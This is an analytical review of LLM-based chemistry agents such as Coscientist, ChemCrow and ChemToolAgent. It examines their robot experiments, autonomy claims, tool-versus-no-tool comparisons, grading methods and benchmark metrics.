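The first tests with the OT-2 used food colouring and a plate with 96 small wells in eight rows of twelve. Gomes told Scientific American that the first request was to draw "something cute" and the system drew a fish. The published prompts were for a red cross, a yellow rectangle, a blue diagonal and one colour on every other line. The Planner had no internet access for these prompts. It had to translate each shape into a list of wells and write a program that picked up a pipette tip, drew up the right colour and dispensed it into each well on the list.

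Boiko and colleagues call the resulting programs "mostly accurate" in the preprint and "accurate" in *Nature*, but do not say how many they tried. GPT-4 could probably have written much of this code without the scaffold, since the basic Opentrons commands predate its training cutoff, but it needed the scaffold to send the code to a robot.

The next task required a measurement. The robot's plate held red, yellow and blue liquids, and the system had to work out which was where. It had an extra command, UVVIS, which sent a plate to a reader that measures how strongly each well absorbs light of different wavelengths. According to the full log in the preprint, the Planner wrote a program to transfer a little of each liquid to a clean plate and dilute it with water, then requested the measurement. It received a file with the absorbance of every well at 41 wavelengths from 350 to 750 nanometres.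 It wrote code to find each sample's peak, got 530, 430 and 630 nm, and correctly identified the samples as red, yellow and blue.

The message that supplied the file also included an instruction for the Planner to think first about how different colours absorb light. Boiko and colleagues write in *Nature* that the system "required" this guiding prompt. A liquid absorbs the light that it does not show, so a red liquid has its absorption peak in the green. Mistaking the peak for the liquid's colour would make the 630 nm sample red and the 430 nm sample blue, leaving yellow for the third. All three labels would be wrong even though the code ran perfectly. GPT-4 explained the principle correctly when prompted but apparently did not apply it unprompted, and no additional instrument would have fixed that.

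*Nature*'s description of the system determining the colours and their positions "without any prior information" also makes the puzzle sound harder than the one in the log. There are 857,280 ways to place three different colours in 96 wells, but the prompt in the preprint gives the three colours and the three wells they might be in, which leaves six possible arrangements. Unless the later paper describes a different run, the task involved very little searching and tested whether the system could plan and interpret a measurement.

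### Two cross-coupling reactions

In their most ambitious experiment, the group asked Coscientist to perform a Suzuki reaction and a Sonogashira reaction. Both use a palladium catalyst to join two carbon atoms, and drug companies rely heavily on such reactions. Both start with an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying a halogen such as bromine or iodine. The Suzuki reaction combines it with a boronic acid, and the Sonogashira reaction combines it with an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond.

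The researchers supplied a plate of ready-made solutions containing one boronic acid, one alkyne, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. The work was divided as follows:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the two reactions | Researchers |
| Stocking the plate with suitable reagents | Researchers |
| Looking up conditions and choosing reagents from the plate | GPT-4, with web search |
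| Calculating volumes | GPT-4, with Python |
| Writing and correcting the robot's program | GPT-4, with the manual |
| Dispensing, heating and shaking | Robot |
| Moving plates | Researchers |
| Identifying the products | Researchers, with a separate instrument |

The design stage took less than four minutes, according to Stoughton in *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the work. Stoughton writes that the system succeeded "on the first try", but later describes the heater–shaker error and the second attempt.

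The group repeated the design stage several times to see how the choices varied. Coscientist always paired the right ingredients, and never chose the boronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. The halide, catalyst and base changed from run to run, partly because the group had GPT-4 sample tokens with considerable randomness, whereas ChemCrow's developers allowed very little. In one run, GPT-4's stated reason for its choice of halide was high reactivity. In another, it picked a less reactive halide, and the stated reason was lower toxicity. A chemist might give either reason, but like the thoughts in any agent's log, they are weak evidence of what caused the choice.

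Boiko and colleagues write that the system "does not make chemistry mistakes" in these runs, but the plate left little room for them. With one boronic acid and one alkyne to choose from, a random choice would be right half the time for each reaction, and most of the remaining combinations would probably have given at least some product. The system did make mistakes when it worked more freely. For example, its plan for the sweetener aspartame in the preprint left a methyl group out of the product.

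Because the plate limited the choice of reagents, the group ran a second test on a computer. Coscientist had to pick suitable ingredients for five common reactions from a large library of compounds written in SMILES. It used web search and RDKit, a chemistry package that its Python code could call. Success varied between reactions and between runs, so its perfect record on the plate did not hold when it had a wider choice of reagents.

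The researchers checked the products by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a vaporised mixture and then breaks each component into charged fragments whose masses help identify it. For both reactions, one component had the same pattern of fragment masses as a pure sample of the expected product. This is better evidence than ChemCrow's developers gave for their robot's products, since they relied on the mass of the whole molecule.

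The Suzuki product, biphenyl (two joined benzene rings), could also have formed through a well-known side reaction, in which two molecules of the boronic acid on the plate combine with each other under palladium catalysis. Most of the product very probably came from the intended reaction, but using a halide with an extra group attached would have settled the question, because the two reactions would then have given different molecules. Boiko and colleagues also report no yields, so the measurements show that some product formed but not how well Coscientist's conditions worked.

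### How autonomous the experiments were

According to *Nature*'s account, people moved the plates by hand, but "no human decision-making was involved". That is true of the steps between the request and the finished robot program, and automating them is a real achievement. But people decided which reagents would be on the plate and judged whether the reactions had worked. Those contributions matter much more than moving the plates, which a robot arm could do without any change to the rest of the system.

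In Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions*, Gomes says that the system plans experiments, executes them "and analyses results". It analysed the results of the colour task with a hint, but Stoughton reports that Daniil Boiko analysed the products of the coupling reactions himself.

Gusev and colleagues require an autonomous laboratory to run a closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. King requires the same of a self-driving laboratory. None of Coscientist's physical experiments completed this loop. The colour task ended with an answer, the coupling reactions ended with samples for a person to analyse, and Boiko and colleagues write that improving the caffeine measurement would need follow-up experiments. Coscientist used earlier results to choose later conditions in a separate yield-optimisation game,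 but it looked up the yields in published datasets instead of running reactions.

The claim of autonomy became more cautious between the preprint and the *Nature* version. The preprint concludes that the system can design, plan and execute complex experiments "autonomously". The *Nature* paper changes this to "(semi-)autonomously" and uses the same hedge in its abstract, although its title still says "autonomous". "Semi-autonomous" without the brackets would describe the physical experiments better.

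Other accounts left out this qualification. Scripps AI Enablement's *Coscientist (CMU)*, a catalogue entry, credits the system with optimising cross-coupling reactions "end-to-end with no human intervention", which treats the physical reactions and the yield-optimisation game as one task. The university's press release, *CMU-Designed Artificially Intelligent Coscientist Automates Scientific Discovery* (Duffy, 2023), claims that a non-organic intelligence had designed, planned and executed a chemistry experiment for the first time. Yet the introduction to the *Nature* paper cites earlier machines that discovered and optimised reactions autonomously. Coscientist was new in that a general language model did the planning from a request in ordinary English. The university and the Foundation both had an interest in the project's success, and The Bradford Era's *Coscientist uses artificial intelligence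 to enhance chemistry research* (2023) reports that Boiko and Gomes were building a company to commercialise it.

Gomes's original aim was more modest than full autonomy. In the press release, he calls the need to write code one of the biggest barriers to using automated laboratories. Coscientist's experiments support this view, because GPT-4 wrote working programs for two different laboratory systems, one of them in a language it had never seen. Boiko and colleagues did not test the system with chemists, whether or not they could program, so we don't know how much either group would gain.

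## The authors' own comparisons with and without tools

The laboratory runs of ChemCrow and Coscientist had no baseline. To measure what the tools added, both research groups also compared their systems with models without tools, on tasks that end in a written answer or a number. Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 on 14 chemistry tasks. Boiko and colleagues compared Coscientist's web search with models that could not browse, and compared GPT-4 with an optimisation algorithm in a guessing game about reaction yields. The new system did better in all three comparisons, but they measure quite different things, and only the guessing game includes a method that doesn't use a language model.

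### ChemCrow against GPT-4

Expert chemists helped write the 14 tasks. Some were to synthesize a compound, such as aspirin or the Parkinson's drug safinamide. Others were to propose a new molecule, such as a relative of paracetamol without a particular chemical group, or to explain why two catalysts give different products. GPT-4 received the same tasks and an instruction to act as an expert chemist, but had no tools or internet access.

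Four expert chemists scored each answer for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task, and said which of the two answers satisfied them more. Bran and colleagues explain in the supplement how they tried to hide which system wrote each answer. They shuffled the order and had a language model rewrite ChemCrow's output as an ordinary summary, without its thoughts and tool calls. They also turned chemical names and SMILES strings into drawings. This was difficult for GPT-4's answers, because the names often didn't match the reactions in the text and some steps could be read in several ways. Someone had to decide what GPT-4 meant before the chemists saw its answers, which could have raised or lowered its scores. The blinding was probably also imperfect, because ChemCrow's synthesis plans came from IBM's software and listed amounts, temperatures and times.

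The first preprint, which covered 12 tasks, gives these average scores out of 10:

| | GPT-4 | ChemCrow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chemistry | 4.79 | 9.25 | 4.46 |
| Task completion | 6.87 | 9.62 | 2.75 |

For that version, Bran and colleagues did the grading themselves, and they recommended that an impartial team of chemists repeat it. They say they checked the answers with "available tools". If these included the programs ChemCrow had called, the graders could have missed a program's mistake in ChemCrow's answer. The panel of four graded the later, 14-task version. The journal article shows the panel's average grades in a chart and reports a strong preference for ChemCrow, but it doesn't say whether any of the four belonged to the research group.

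The panel saw little difference in quality of reasoning, which makes sense because GPT-4 did the reasoning in both systems. The article's conclusion nevertheless lists reasoning among ChemCrow's advantages. The panel found that ChemCrow did better at getting the chemistry right and finishing the task.

GPT-4 without tools did better than ChemCrow on a few well-known compounds (DEET, paracetamol and aspirin). Bran and colleagues attribute this to memorised syntheses. ChemCrow could draw on them too, but was instructed to prefer tools. An agent free to choose between recall and tools might have matched GPT-4 on these compounds and kept ChemCrow's lead on the others.

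The article says that ChemCrow's lead over GPT-4 was largest on the more complex tasks. How familiar GPT-4 was with each molecule may explain the pattern just as well. DEET and Takemoto's catalyst are both made in one step, but GPT-4 did well on DEET, which appears in many textbooks and web pages, and failed on the catalyst, which appears mostly in specialist papers.

The sample was small, and the chart may make it look larger than it was. Its 95% confidence intervals rest on 56 scores per criterion, from four chemists and 14 tasks. (The supplement gives no scores for one task, in which ChemCrow stopped after identifying an explosive, so the real number may be 52.) These scores are not independent, because four chemists who read the same wrong answer will all tend to mark it down. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two chemists' scores for the same answer, the 56 scores carry as much information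 as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{56}{1 + 3\rho}$$

independent ones. That is 22 for $\rho = 0.5$, and only 14 if the chemists always agree. In the second case, an interval that treats all 56 as independent should be twice as wide. A gap of more than four points would easily survive this, but a claim about one type of task, which rests on a handful of answers, might not. Larger sets of questions came later, with agents such as ChemToolAgent.

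A more serious problem is the choice of tasks. Bran and colleagues wrote them to test how well models use chemistry tools, and they acknowledge an "implicit bias in task selection". For example, some tasks asked for the price of a molecule, and only ChemCrow had a price database. The scores on the synthesis tasks mostly compare IBM's planner with GPT-4's memory. Without a score for the planner alone, they don't show what the agent added.

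### Why the model grader preferred GPT-4

Bran and colleagues also had a separate copy of GPT-4, which they call EvaluatorGPT, grade the answers. In the first preprint it rated the two systems about equally. In the journal version it rated GPT-4 higher, which was the opposite of the chemists' verdict.

Takemoto's catalyst is the clearest case. ChemCrow proposed one reaction, with amounts and conditions. GPT-4 proposed a six-step route that included several *protecting groups*, temporary caps that protect one part of a molecule while chemists change another. Bran and colleagues point out in the supplement that the protecting groups were unnecessary and that the route does not lead to the catalyst. The catalyst has a ring of six carbons, with a nitrogen atom on each of two neighbouring carbons. GPT-4's route started with a ring that had nitrogen at one of these positions and oxygen at the other,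 and no step replaced the oxygen.

EvaluatorGPT gave this answer the higher grade. Its evaluation credited GPT-4 with addressing handedness and protecting groups, and described the answer as one that "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Good answers to hard synthesis questions often discuss these topics. Mentioning them is a reasonable sign of quality in text by human chemists, who rarely learn the vocabulary without the chemistry, but it is a less reliable sign in text by a language model, which can produce the vocabulary alone.

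The average scores in the first preprint show the same thing. The human graders gave GPT-4 about two points more for completion than for correctness, while ChemCrow's two scores differed by less than half a point. GPT-4's answers looked considerably better than they were, so a grader that judged by appearance would have missed much of ChemCrow's advantage.

EvaluatorGPT could detect when an answer was plainly missing. In one early task, a user asked about the hazards of making tetrahydrocannabinol, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. ChemCrow looked up the substances involved, while GPT-4 gave general advice on laboratory safety. EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow 9 out of 10 and GPT-4 only 5, because GPT-4 had not supplied the information. But ChemCrow's answer strangely listed "HIV transmission risk" among the compound's dangers, and EvaluatorGPT objected only that some information was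 unavailable and that ChemCrow had suggested a web search.

EvaluatorGPT and the chemists disagreed partly because their instructions differed. The chemists had to score the correctness of the chemistry. EvaluatorGPT's instructions in the first preprint were to act as a teacher with two students and to consider only the quality and clarity of the thought process and whether the answer addressed the whole problem. The prompt contained no instruction to check the facts and no reference answer.

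Bran and colleagues conclude that a model without the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. This is plausible when a model grades its own answers alongside another system's, since whatever misled GPT-4 when it answered could mislead it again when it graded. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was unreliable as a grader with one prompt, but the general conclusion is too strong because checking is often easier than solving. Someone who couldn't plan the synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst could still count the nitrogen atoms, and GPT-4 might have found the error if its prompt had asked it to compare the final product with the target.

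A better automated grader would use programs for the parts that can be checked exactly. OPSIN could detect names that describe no molecule, and a short script could compare the structure at the end of a route with the structure in the request. The model would then judge only the rest, such as whether the explanation fits the reaction. Planting known errors in good answers and counting how many the grader finds would also help. Newer models have far more chemical knowledge than GPT-4 had, so they would presumably find more of these errors, but people also use them to grade harder work.

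If EvaluatorGPT had been the only judge, Bran and colleagues would have concluded that 18 tools made GPT-4 worse, but the chemists disagreed with it. Evaluators mostly use automated grading because they cannot afford enough experts, and this kind of error is hardest to discover when experts are lacking.

### Web search on seven common compounds

The test by Boiko and colleagues was closer to a proper tool ablation, because it added a single tool, web search, to the same model. They asked models for detailed syntheses of seven common compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ibuprofen, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered with and without Coscientist's search module. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, one of the best open models at the time, answered only without it.

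The graders used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct and very detailed procedure |
| 4 | Correct and detailed, but without quantities |
| 3 | Correct chemistry, but no step-by-step procedure |
| 2 | Extremely vague or unworkable |
| 1 | Wrong, or did not follow the instructions |

A score below 3 counted as a failure. Among the models without search, GPT-4 did best, with Claude 1.3 close behind. GPT-3.5 did much worse, and Falcon failed on most compounds.

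Search helped most with ibuprofen and nitroaniline. Every model without search got ibuprofen wrong, and GPT-4 with search was the only system to reach a score of 3. For nitroaniline, a model that reasons from general rules is likely to suggest the obvious direct reaction, which gives a mixture with very little of the desired product. GPT-4 found a correct synthesis only occasionally without search, but scored 5 in every trial with it. Search should be good at answering questions like this, where the obvious answer is wrong and the right one has been published.

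GPT-4 with search also scored 5 in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin and phenolphthalein, but it did worse than some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Boiko and colleagues suggest that these compounds are so common that the models could already answer without search. Search would then have added little, and a summary of a few web pages may have left out details that GPT-4 would otherwise have given.

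This resembles ChemCrow's losses to GPT-4 alone on DEET, paracetamol and aspirin, except that Coscientist's search got full marks for paracetamol and aspirin. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different graders and scales, but the tools also worked differently. For a famous drug, a web search can find a complete procedure that somebody has already carried out, whereas ChemCrow's planner had to predict one.

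The scale makes the size of the benefit hard to judge because it combines correctness with detail. A model that writes a correct aspirin synthesis without quantities gets a 4, and one that copies the quantities from a web page gets a 5. That rise counts as much in the average as a rise from 2, a failure, to 3, a success. The share of answers scoring 3 or above would have been more informative. On that measure, the article clearly shows that search turned failures into correct answers for only two compounds, ibuprofen and nitroaniline. Boiko and colleagues also warn that the labelling is "inherently subjective" and could vary between graders, and the article mentions no attempt to hide which model wrote each answer.

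GPT-3.5 with search did worse than GPT-4 with search, mainly because it didn't follow the output format instructions. The tool's benefit therefore depended on the model, which is one requirement for capability multiplication in the strict sense. But nobody tested a person using a search engine, and a chemistry student could probably have found a correct synthesis of each of these textbook compounds within minutes.

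### Twenty guesses at a reaction yield

In the guessing game, GPT-4 had to find the conditions that give a reaction its highest yield. Boiko and colleagues used two published datasets in which chemists had measured every combination of conditions. One contains Suzuki reactions with different bases, solvents and *ligands*, molecules that attach to the palladium catalyst and change how it behaves. The other contains Buchwald–Hartwig reactions, which join carbon to nitrogen, with different ligands, bases and additives.

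In each round, GPT-4 chose a combination, gave a chemical reason for it and commented on the previous result. A program looked up the yield in the dataset and returned it. The game lasted at most 20 rounds, enough to try 5.2% of the about 385 possible combinations in the Suzuki dataset and 6.9% of the about 290 in the other.

Raw yields would be a poor score, since some reactions work well under almost any conditions. The group used the *normalised advantage* instead. If $y_t$ is the yield in round $t$, $\bar{y}$ the average yield over all combinations and $y_{\max}$ the highest, then

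$$A_t = \frac{y_t - \bar{y}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}}$$

Suppose the average yield is 40%, the maximum is 100% and GPT-4 finds a combination that gives 85%. Then

$$A_t = \frac{85 - 40}{100 - 40} = \frac{45}{60} = 0.75$$

GPT-4's result is three quarters of the way from an average guess to the best possible one. A yield of 40% would score 0, and a yield of 10% would score −0.5.

The second measure, the *normalised maximum advantage*, is the best score so far:

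$$M_t = \max(A_1, A_2, \dots, A_t)$$

With the same average and maximum, yields of 25, 70, 55 and 85% would give $A$ values of −0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and $M$ values of −0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A chemist who only wants one good set of conditions cares about $M$. The sequence of $A$ values shows whether the guesses are improving.

Random guessing scores 0 on $A$ on average, but its $M$ still rises, because $M$ keeps the best of many tries. The chance that 20 random guesses include at least one from the top tenth of all combinations is about

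$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

A good final $M$ is therefore impressive only if it is clearly better than what random guessing would have reached by the same round.

GPT-4's $A$ values rose during the game, which random guessing would not produce. The group also ran a version in which the prompt included ten yields from random combinations. With these yields, GPT-4 avoided the poor first guesses it sometimes made without them, but both versions ended at the same $M$. GPT-3.5 produced very few usable results, mostly because it could not write its choices in the required data format. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether a model with more chemical knowledge makes better use of feedback.

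### What the game measures

The game used no laboratory equipment, and GPT-4 did not need to search the web, read a manual or write code for a robot. Its only outside input was the yield of its last guess. The game therefore tests whether GPT-4 can use results to choose the next experiment, the step that was missing from Coscientist's physical reactions. This step is easier here than in a laboratory, because a dataset always returns the same yield for the same conditions, with no air bubbles or failed runs.

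Unlike the other comparisons, the game includes a score for tools alone, which comes from an optimisation algorithm that uses the same yields without a language model. GPT-4's first guess without prior data gives the score for the model alone, and its later guesses give the score for the combination. The combination won on the published charts, but how much this proves depends on where GPT-4's improvement came from and how good the algorithm was.

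Boiko and colleagues treat rising $A$ values as evidence of chemical reasoning. The rise does show that GPT-4 used the feedback, but a player who knew no chemistry could also improve by changing the solvent, keeping the new one if the yield went up, and then doing the same with the base. To test whether GPT-4 relied on chemical knowledge, one could replace the compound names with arbitrary labels such as "ligand 7" and see how much worse it gets. The group made a related comparison on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, between chemical names and SMILES strings. The two versions did about equally well, and in some cases GPT-4 commented sensibly on a compound's electronic properties when it had only the SMILES string. But the scores would also be equal if GPT-4 mainly kept track of which label had done well, since names and strings work equally well as labels.

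Another possibility is that GPT-4 saw both datasets in training, since they date from 2018, about three years before its training data ended. Boiko and colleagues say that this is unclear, but argue that if it had, its first guesses should have been better. Their argument makes it unlikely that GPT-4 could recite the whole table, but it is weaker against partial memory. For example, GPT-4 might remember a sentence in one of the papers about which ligands worked best, and this might influence later guesses more than the first. General knowledge of Suzuki reactions from thousands of other papers would be legitimate, because GPT-4 would also have it when faced with a new reaction. Testing GPT-4 on an unpublished dataset would settle the question. So would swapping the yields between ligands, because GPT-4 would then do worse if it relied on memory but would still improve if it relied on feedback.

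### Whether the opponent was a fair one

GPT-4's opponent was *Bayesian optimisation*, an established method for choosing experiments. It fits a statistical model to the yields measured so far, which gives every untried combination $x$ a predicted yield $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. One common rule is to try the combination with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

The method explores combinations it has little data on when $\kappa$ is large, and stays close to those that have already worked when $\kappa$ is small.

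GPT-4 scored higher than the algorithm on both $A$ and $M$, with and without the ten prior yields. The algorithm's $A$ values stayed near zero throughout the game, so its guesses were on average no better than random. Boiko and colleagues note that the algorithm may only have been exploring more than GPT-4, so they recommend comparing $M$. They also found that changing the number of starting samples did not help the algorithm, and that the pattern was the same for every pair of starting materials in the Suzuki data.

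Still, an optimiser that does no better than chance after 20 rounds is a weak baseline. Exploration helps only if enough rounds remain to use what it finds, and a version designed for such a short run could have stopped exploring after about ten. GPT-4 also started with an advantage, because it was trained on a large amount of chemistry text, while an optimiser has only the information its designers encode in the description of each compound. That advantage is real for a laboratory choosing between the two, so the comparison is fair for that purpose. It is not a fair test of reasoning from data, because GPT-4 could have won through prior knowledge. An experienced chemist with 20 guesses, or a script that changes one condition at a time, would have been a useful third comparison, but the article reports neither.

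Other researchers cannot repeat exactly the same comparison with a stronger baseline. Boiko and colleagues cited safety concerns and postponed the full release of their data, code and prompts until the United States had developed regulations for AI in science. They gave the journal's reviewers access to a working version and published a simpler implementation, which they warn may not produce the same results. The reaction datasets were already in the literature, so anyone could build a similar game.

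## Later benchmarks that switch the tools on and off

Bran and colleagues graded ChemCrow on 14 tasks that they had chosen with its tools in mind. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a later study from Ohio State University, tested whether tools also help with chemistry questions that were not written for agents. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with and without tools, on 1,086 questions from existing datasets. Those models are old, so the scores are out of date. The design is still useful because the paper reports each task separately and includes results for specialist programs run without a language model.

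ChemToolAgent has 29 tools and runs the same loop of thoughts, actions and observations as ChemCrow. Sixteen of the tools are new, and six are repaired or improved versions of ChemCrow's, some of which had stopped working. The new tools include neural networks that predict a molecule's properties, such as whether it can pass from the blood into the brain.

The questions came from two kinds of source. SMolInstruct, a dataset of 14 specialised tasks on molecules and reactions, supplied 50 questions per task. The other 386 were exam questions: 70 at high-school and college level, 223 college calculations and 93 graduate-level questions. GPT-4o's percentages on some of them were:

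| Task | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure to systematic name | 0 | 70 | +70 |
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 78 | +66 |
| Retrosynthesis, one step | 0 | 42 | +42 |
| Side effects of a drug | 44 | 70 | +26 |
| Blocking HIV | 86 | 94 | +8 |
| College calculations | 60.7 | 60.1 | −0.6 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | −6.7 |
| High-school and college questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | −9.5 |

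The drop on the graduate-level questions is about six questions out of 93, which on its own could be chance. But Claude's score fell by almost as much, from 52.3% to 45.9%, and ChemCrow did worse than the model alone on all three exams, whichever model it used. ChemCrow with GPT-4o scored 27.5% on the graduate-level questions, where guessing among four options would average 25%.

### Why a ratio is a poor measure of the gain

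It is tempting to summarise such results by saying that tools make a model so many times better. For reaction prediction, the ratio is

$$\frac{S_{\text{both}}}{S_{\text{model}}} = \frac{78}{12} = 6.5$$

For structure-to-name conversion it would be 70 divided by 0, which has no value. Calling the gain infinite would be wrong too, because zero right answers out of 50 doesn't mean that GPT-4o can never do the task. A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time still has a one-in-twenty chance of failing 50 times in a row:

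$$(1 - 0.058)^{50} \approx 0.05$$

The true ratio could therefore be about 12, or a thousand. Ratios are almost as unreliable when the baseline is just above zero. Claude got one name right out of 50 (2%) without tools and scored 70% with them, a ratio of 35. One more lucky answer without tools would have halved the ratio to 17.5 but reduced the gain only from 68 percentage points to 66.

Ratios also understate improvements near the top of the scale. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting whether a molecule blocks HIV rose from 86% to 94%, a ratio of 1.09, but its errors fell from 14% to 6%. That is a large difference for a chemist who has to check every answer. Reporting both scores avoids these problems.

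An average over several tasks has a different weakness, since it depends on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains. If nine tenths of the questions were graduate-level exam questions and one tenth were reaction predictions, GPT-4o's average change would be

$$0.9 \times (-6.7) + 0.1 \times 66 \approx 0.6$$

points. A reader of that average would conclude that tools make no difference, when they help enormously with one task and probably do harm in the other.

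GPT-4o's score of zero on retrosynthesis also depends on the grading. It wrote valid molecules 84% of the time, but none of its answers exactly matched the recorded one. Chemists can often make a molecule in several ways, and the grading accepts only the recorded reaction. GPT-4o may have proposed other workable reactions, and the tool's 42% is probably too low for the same reason.

### How far the tool sets the ceiling

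A chemistry expert and two doctoral students sorted the errors that the agent made with GPT-4o. They attributed 101 of the 102 errors on the specialised tasks to the tools, mostly neural networks that made wrong predictions, and one to the model. Yu and colleagues published a case in which the agent typed "SMILES:" in front of a structure, and the tool for side effects rejected it as invalid. The agent made the same mistake with a second tool, then asked a language model for a general opinion and answered wrongly.

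Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on most of these tasks without tools, but the two did about equally well with them. Together with the error analysis, this suggests that the tool's accuracy sets the ceiling, and that the model only has to pass the question to the right program. The specialist programs' own scores allow a check, because they fill the "tools alone" cell:

| Task | Specialist program alone | Agent with GPT-4o | Agent with Claude |
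|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction | 78 | 78 | 80 |
| Retrosynthesis, one step | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Structure to name | 54 | 70 | 70 |
| Name to structure | 68 | 64 | 68 |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 90 | 82 | 58 |
| Molecule from a description | 32 | 28 | 44 |

The inference holds almost exactly for reaction prediction and retrosynthesis. With GPT-4o, the agent outscored the bare model by 66 points on reaction prediction and 42 on retrosynthesis, but its gain over the better of the two parts, $G$, was zero on both. On structure-to-name conversion, the agent beat the specialist by 16 points, but its tool also searches two databases, so the extra points probably came from the databases rather than the language model.

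The tools that builders choose for an agent limit how well it can score. ChemToolAgent's tool for turning names into structures combines the same two databases with a neural network, and the agent scored 64%. Adding OPSIN, which is about 99% accurate, would very likely have raised the score a good deal without any change to the model.

The toxicity scores show that an agent can also perform much worse than its tool. Claude had a toxicity predictor and still scored 58%, close to its 50% without tools. It may have overruled the predictor or used it badly. In another published case, GPT-4o discarded a correct prediction. The predictor gave a molecule a 7.85% chance of being toxic, but the agent then checked a database, got a conflicting result and used the database result instead. Yu and colleagues count this as a tool error because the tools disagreed, although the agent already had the right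 answer. Counting such cases as agent errors would bring the tools' share of the errors below 99%.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for capability multiplication. The task is to write a molecule's structure from an English description. ChemCrow has no tool for this, yet it scored 34% with GPT-4o and 40% with Claude, while the same models without tools scored 10% and 12%. Presumably the model identified the compound from the description, and a tool then supplied the structure.

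*ChemHTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly that combination on 100 descriptions. GPT-4o alone got 1% exactly right, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 2%. A GPT-4o agent with a single tool, which turns names into structures, got 25%. The tool alone would presumably have scored about zero, because it needs a name and the questions contain descriptions, so nearly all of the 24-point gain came from using the model and the tool together.

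Li and colleagues also tried to beat the best specialist by using tools in sequence. Their program tests combinations of tools on 100 training examples, keeps the best one as a new tool, and adds further layers in the same way until the score stops rising. ChemDFM, a language model trained on chemistry, scored 32% alone. An agent that could call it scored 35%, and 34% when it could also call the name converter. The optimised sequence scored 38%. The gain of six right answers in 100 over ChemDFM could be luck, but the wrong answers also moved closer to the target. The average on one measure of molecular similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.67 to 0.80. A single tool's accuracy therefore limits only an agent that calls one tool and repeats its output.

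### Why the exam answers got worse

On the high-school and college questions, over 90% of 64 errors were reasoning errors. The agent usually chose a sensible method but made a mistake partway through. One question asks what remains when a gram of rubidium reacts with a gram of bromine. The agent correctly converted both masses to moles with Python. It then wrote that the rubidium would need 0.00585 moles of bromine and that 0.0063 were available, but concluded that the bromine would run out first, when the rubidium would.

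In another question, the agent had to find the difference between two carbon signals on a 600 MHz spectrometer. That figure is the frequency for hydrogen, and carbon signals appear at about a quarter of it. The agent overlooked this and multiplied by 600 in Python, which gave a precise but wrong answer of 30.7 kHz instead of 7.73 kHz. In a third case, the agent used a tool to look up the structures of two common solvents, then made an algebra mistake in a step it did without Python.

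GPT-4o might have made any of these mistakes without tools, but it made fewer. Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The agent has to choose tools, format inputs and interpret outputs as well as solve the problem, which may distract it. Tool outputs can also contradict the model's own knowledge. When asked which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity (the energy released when an atom gains an electron), the agent first recalled the correct trend across the periodic table. It then searched the web and accepted the answer it found, silicon, although the correct answer was calcium.

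In principle, the tools should never have lowered the score, because one of the 29, AiExpert, is the same language model answering a question directly. The agent could have passed each exam question to AiExpert and matched the score of the model without tools, but its instructions did not lead it to do so.

Better instructions recovered much of the loss. The group added five worked examples to the prompt, which showed the agent how to solve such questions with tools. The agent with Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above Claude's 78.6% with five examples and no tools. With GPT-4o it rose from 71.0% to 75.7%, still below the bare model's 79.0%. The damage was therefore partly due to the prompt, and a test that tries only one prompt can mistake a clumsy scaffold for a useless set of tools. (The group had also removed questions that every model answered correctly in a trial run, which makes all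 these differences larger than they would be on an ordinary exam.)

Scores on the calculation questions support the same view. Claude often wrote Python for these questions, and its score rose from 60.7% to 65.9%, while GPT-4o had the same tools and did not improve.

### Crucible Bench

Most of ChemToolAgent's specialised questions needed one call to one program. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of longer tasks, Crucible Bench, with 1,078 test tasks from 18 published datasets. The tasks cover molecular design, synthesis planning, robot protocols, choosing reaction conditions, simulation and interpreting measurements. Agents get 75 specialist tools and may make between 10 and 100 tool calls, depending on the task.

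Liu and colleagues grade the results with programs, which avoids EvaluatorGPT's problem with fluent wrong answers. A proposed synthesis route must match the one in a patent, and a calculated energy must lie within a set distance of the reference value. The agents run their code offline, so they cannot look up the answers.

The score for choosing reaction conditions also corrects a weakness in Coscientist's guessing game, which used the average yield as its baseline. Crucible Bench compares the agent's best yield, $y$, with the best that random guessing would reach on average in the same number of experiments, $\bar{y}_{\text{rand}}$:

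$$\frac{y - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}{y_{\max} - \bar{y}_{\text{rand}}}$$

Suppose the average yield is 40%, the maximum is 95%, and random guessing would typically find 70%. An agent that finds 80% would score 0.73 on Coscientist's measure but 0.4 here. A result worse than random guessing scores 0.

Liu and colleagues tested 14 models in a single-agent loop, then ran the same tasks with all tool calls disabled. The models included smaller open ones from OpenAI and Google, but not the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1.

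| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 | 2.0 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.153 | 0.306 | 0.153 | 2.0 |
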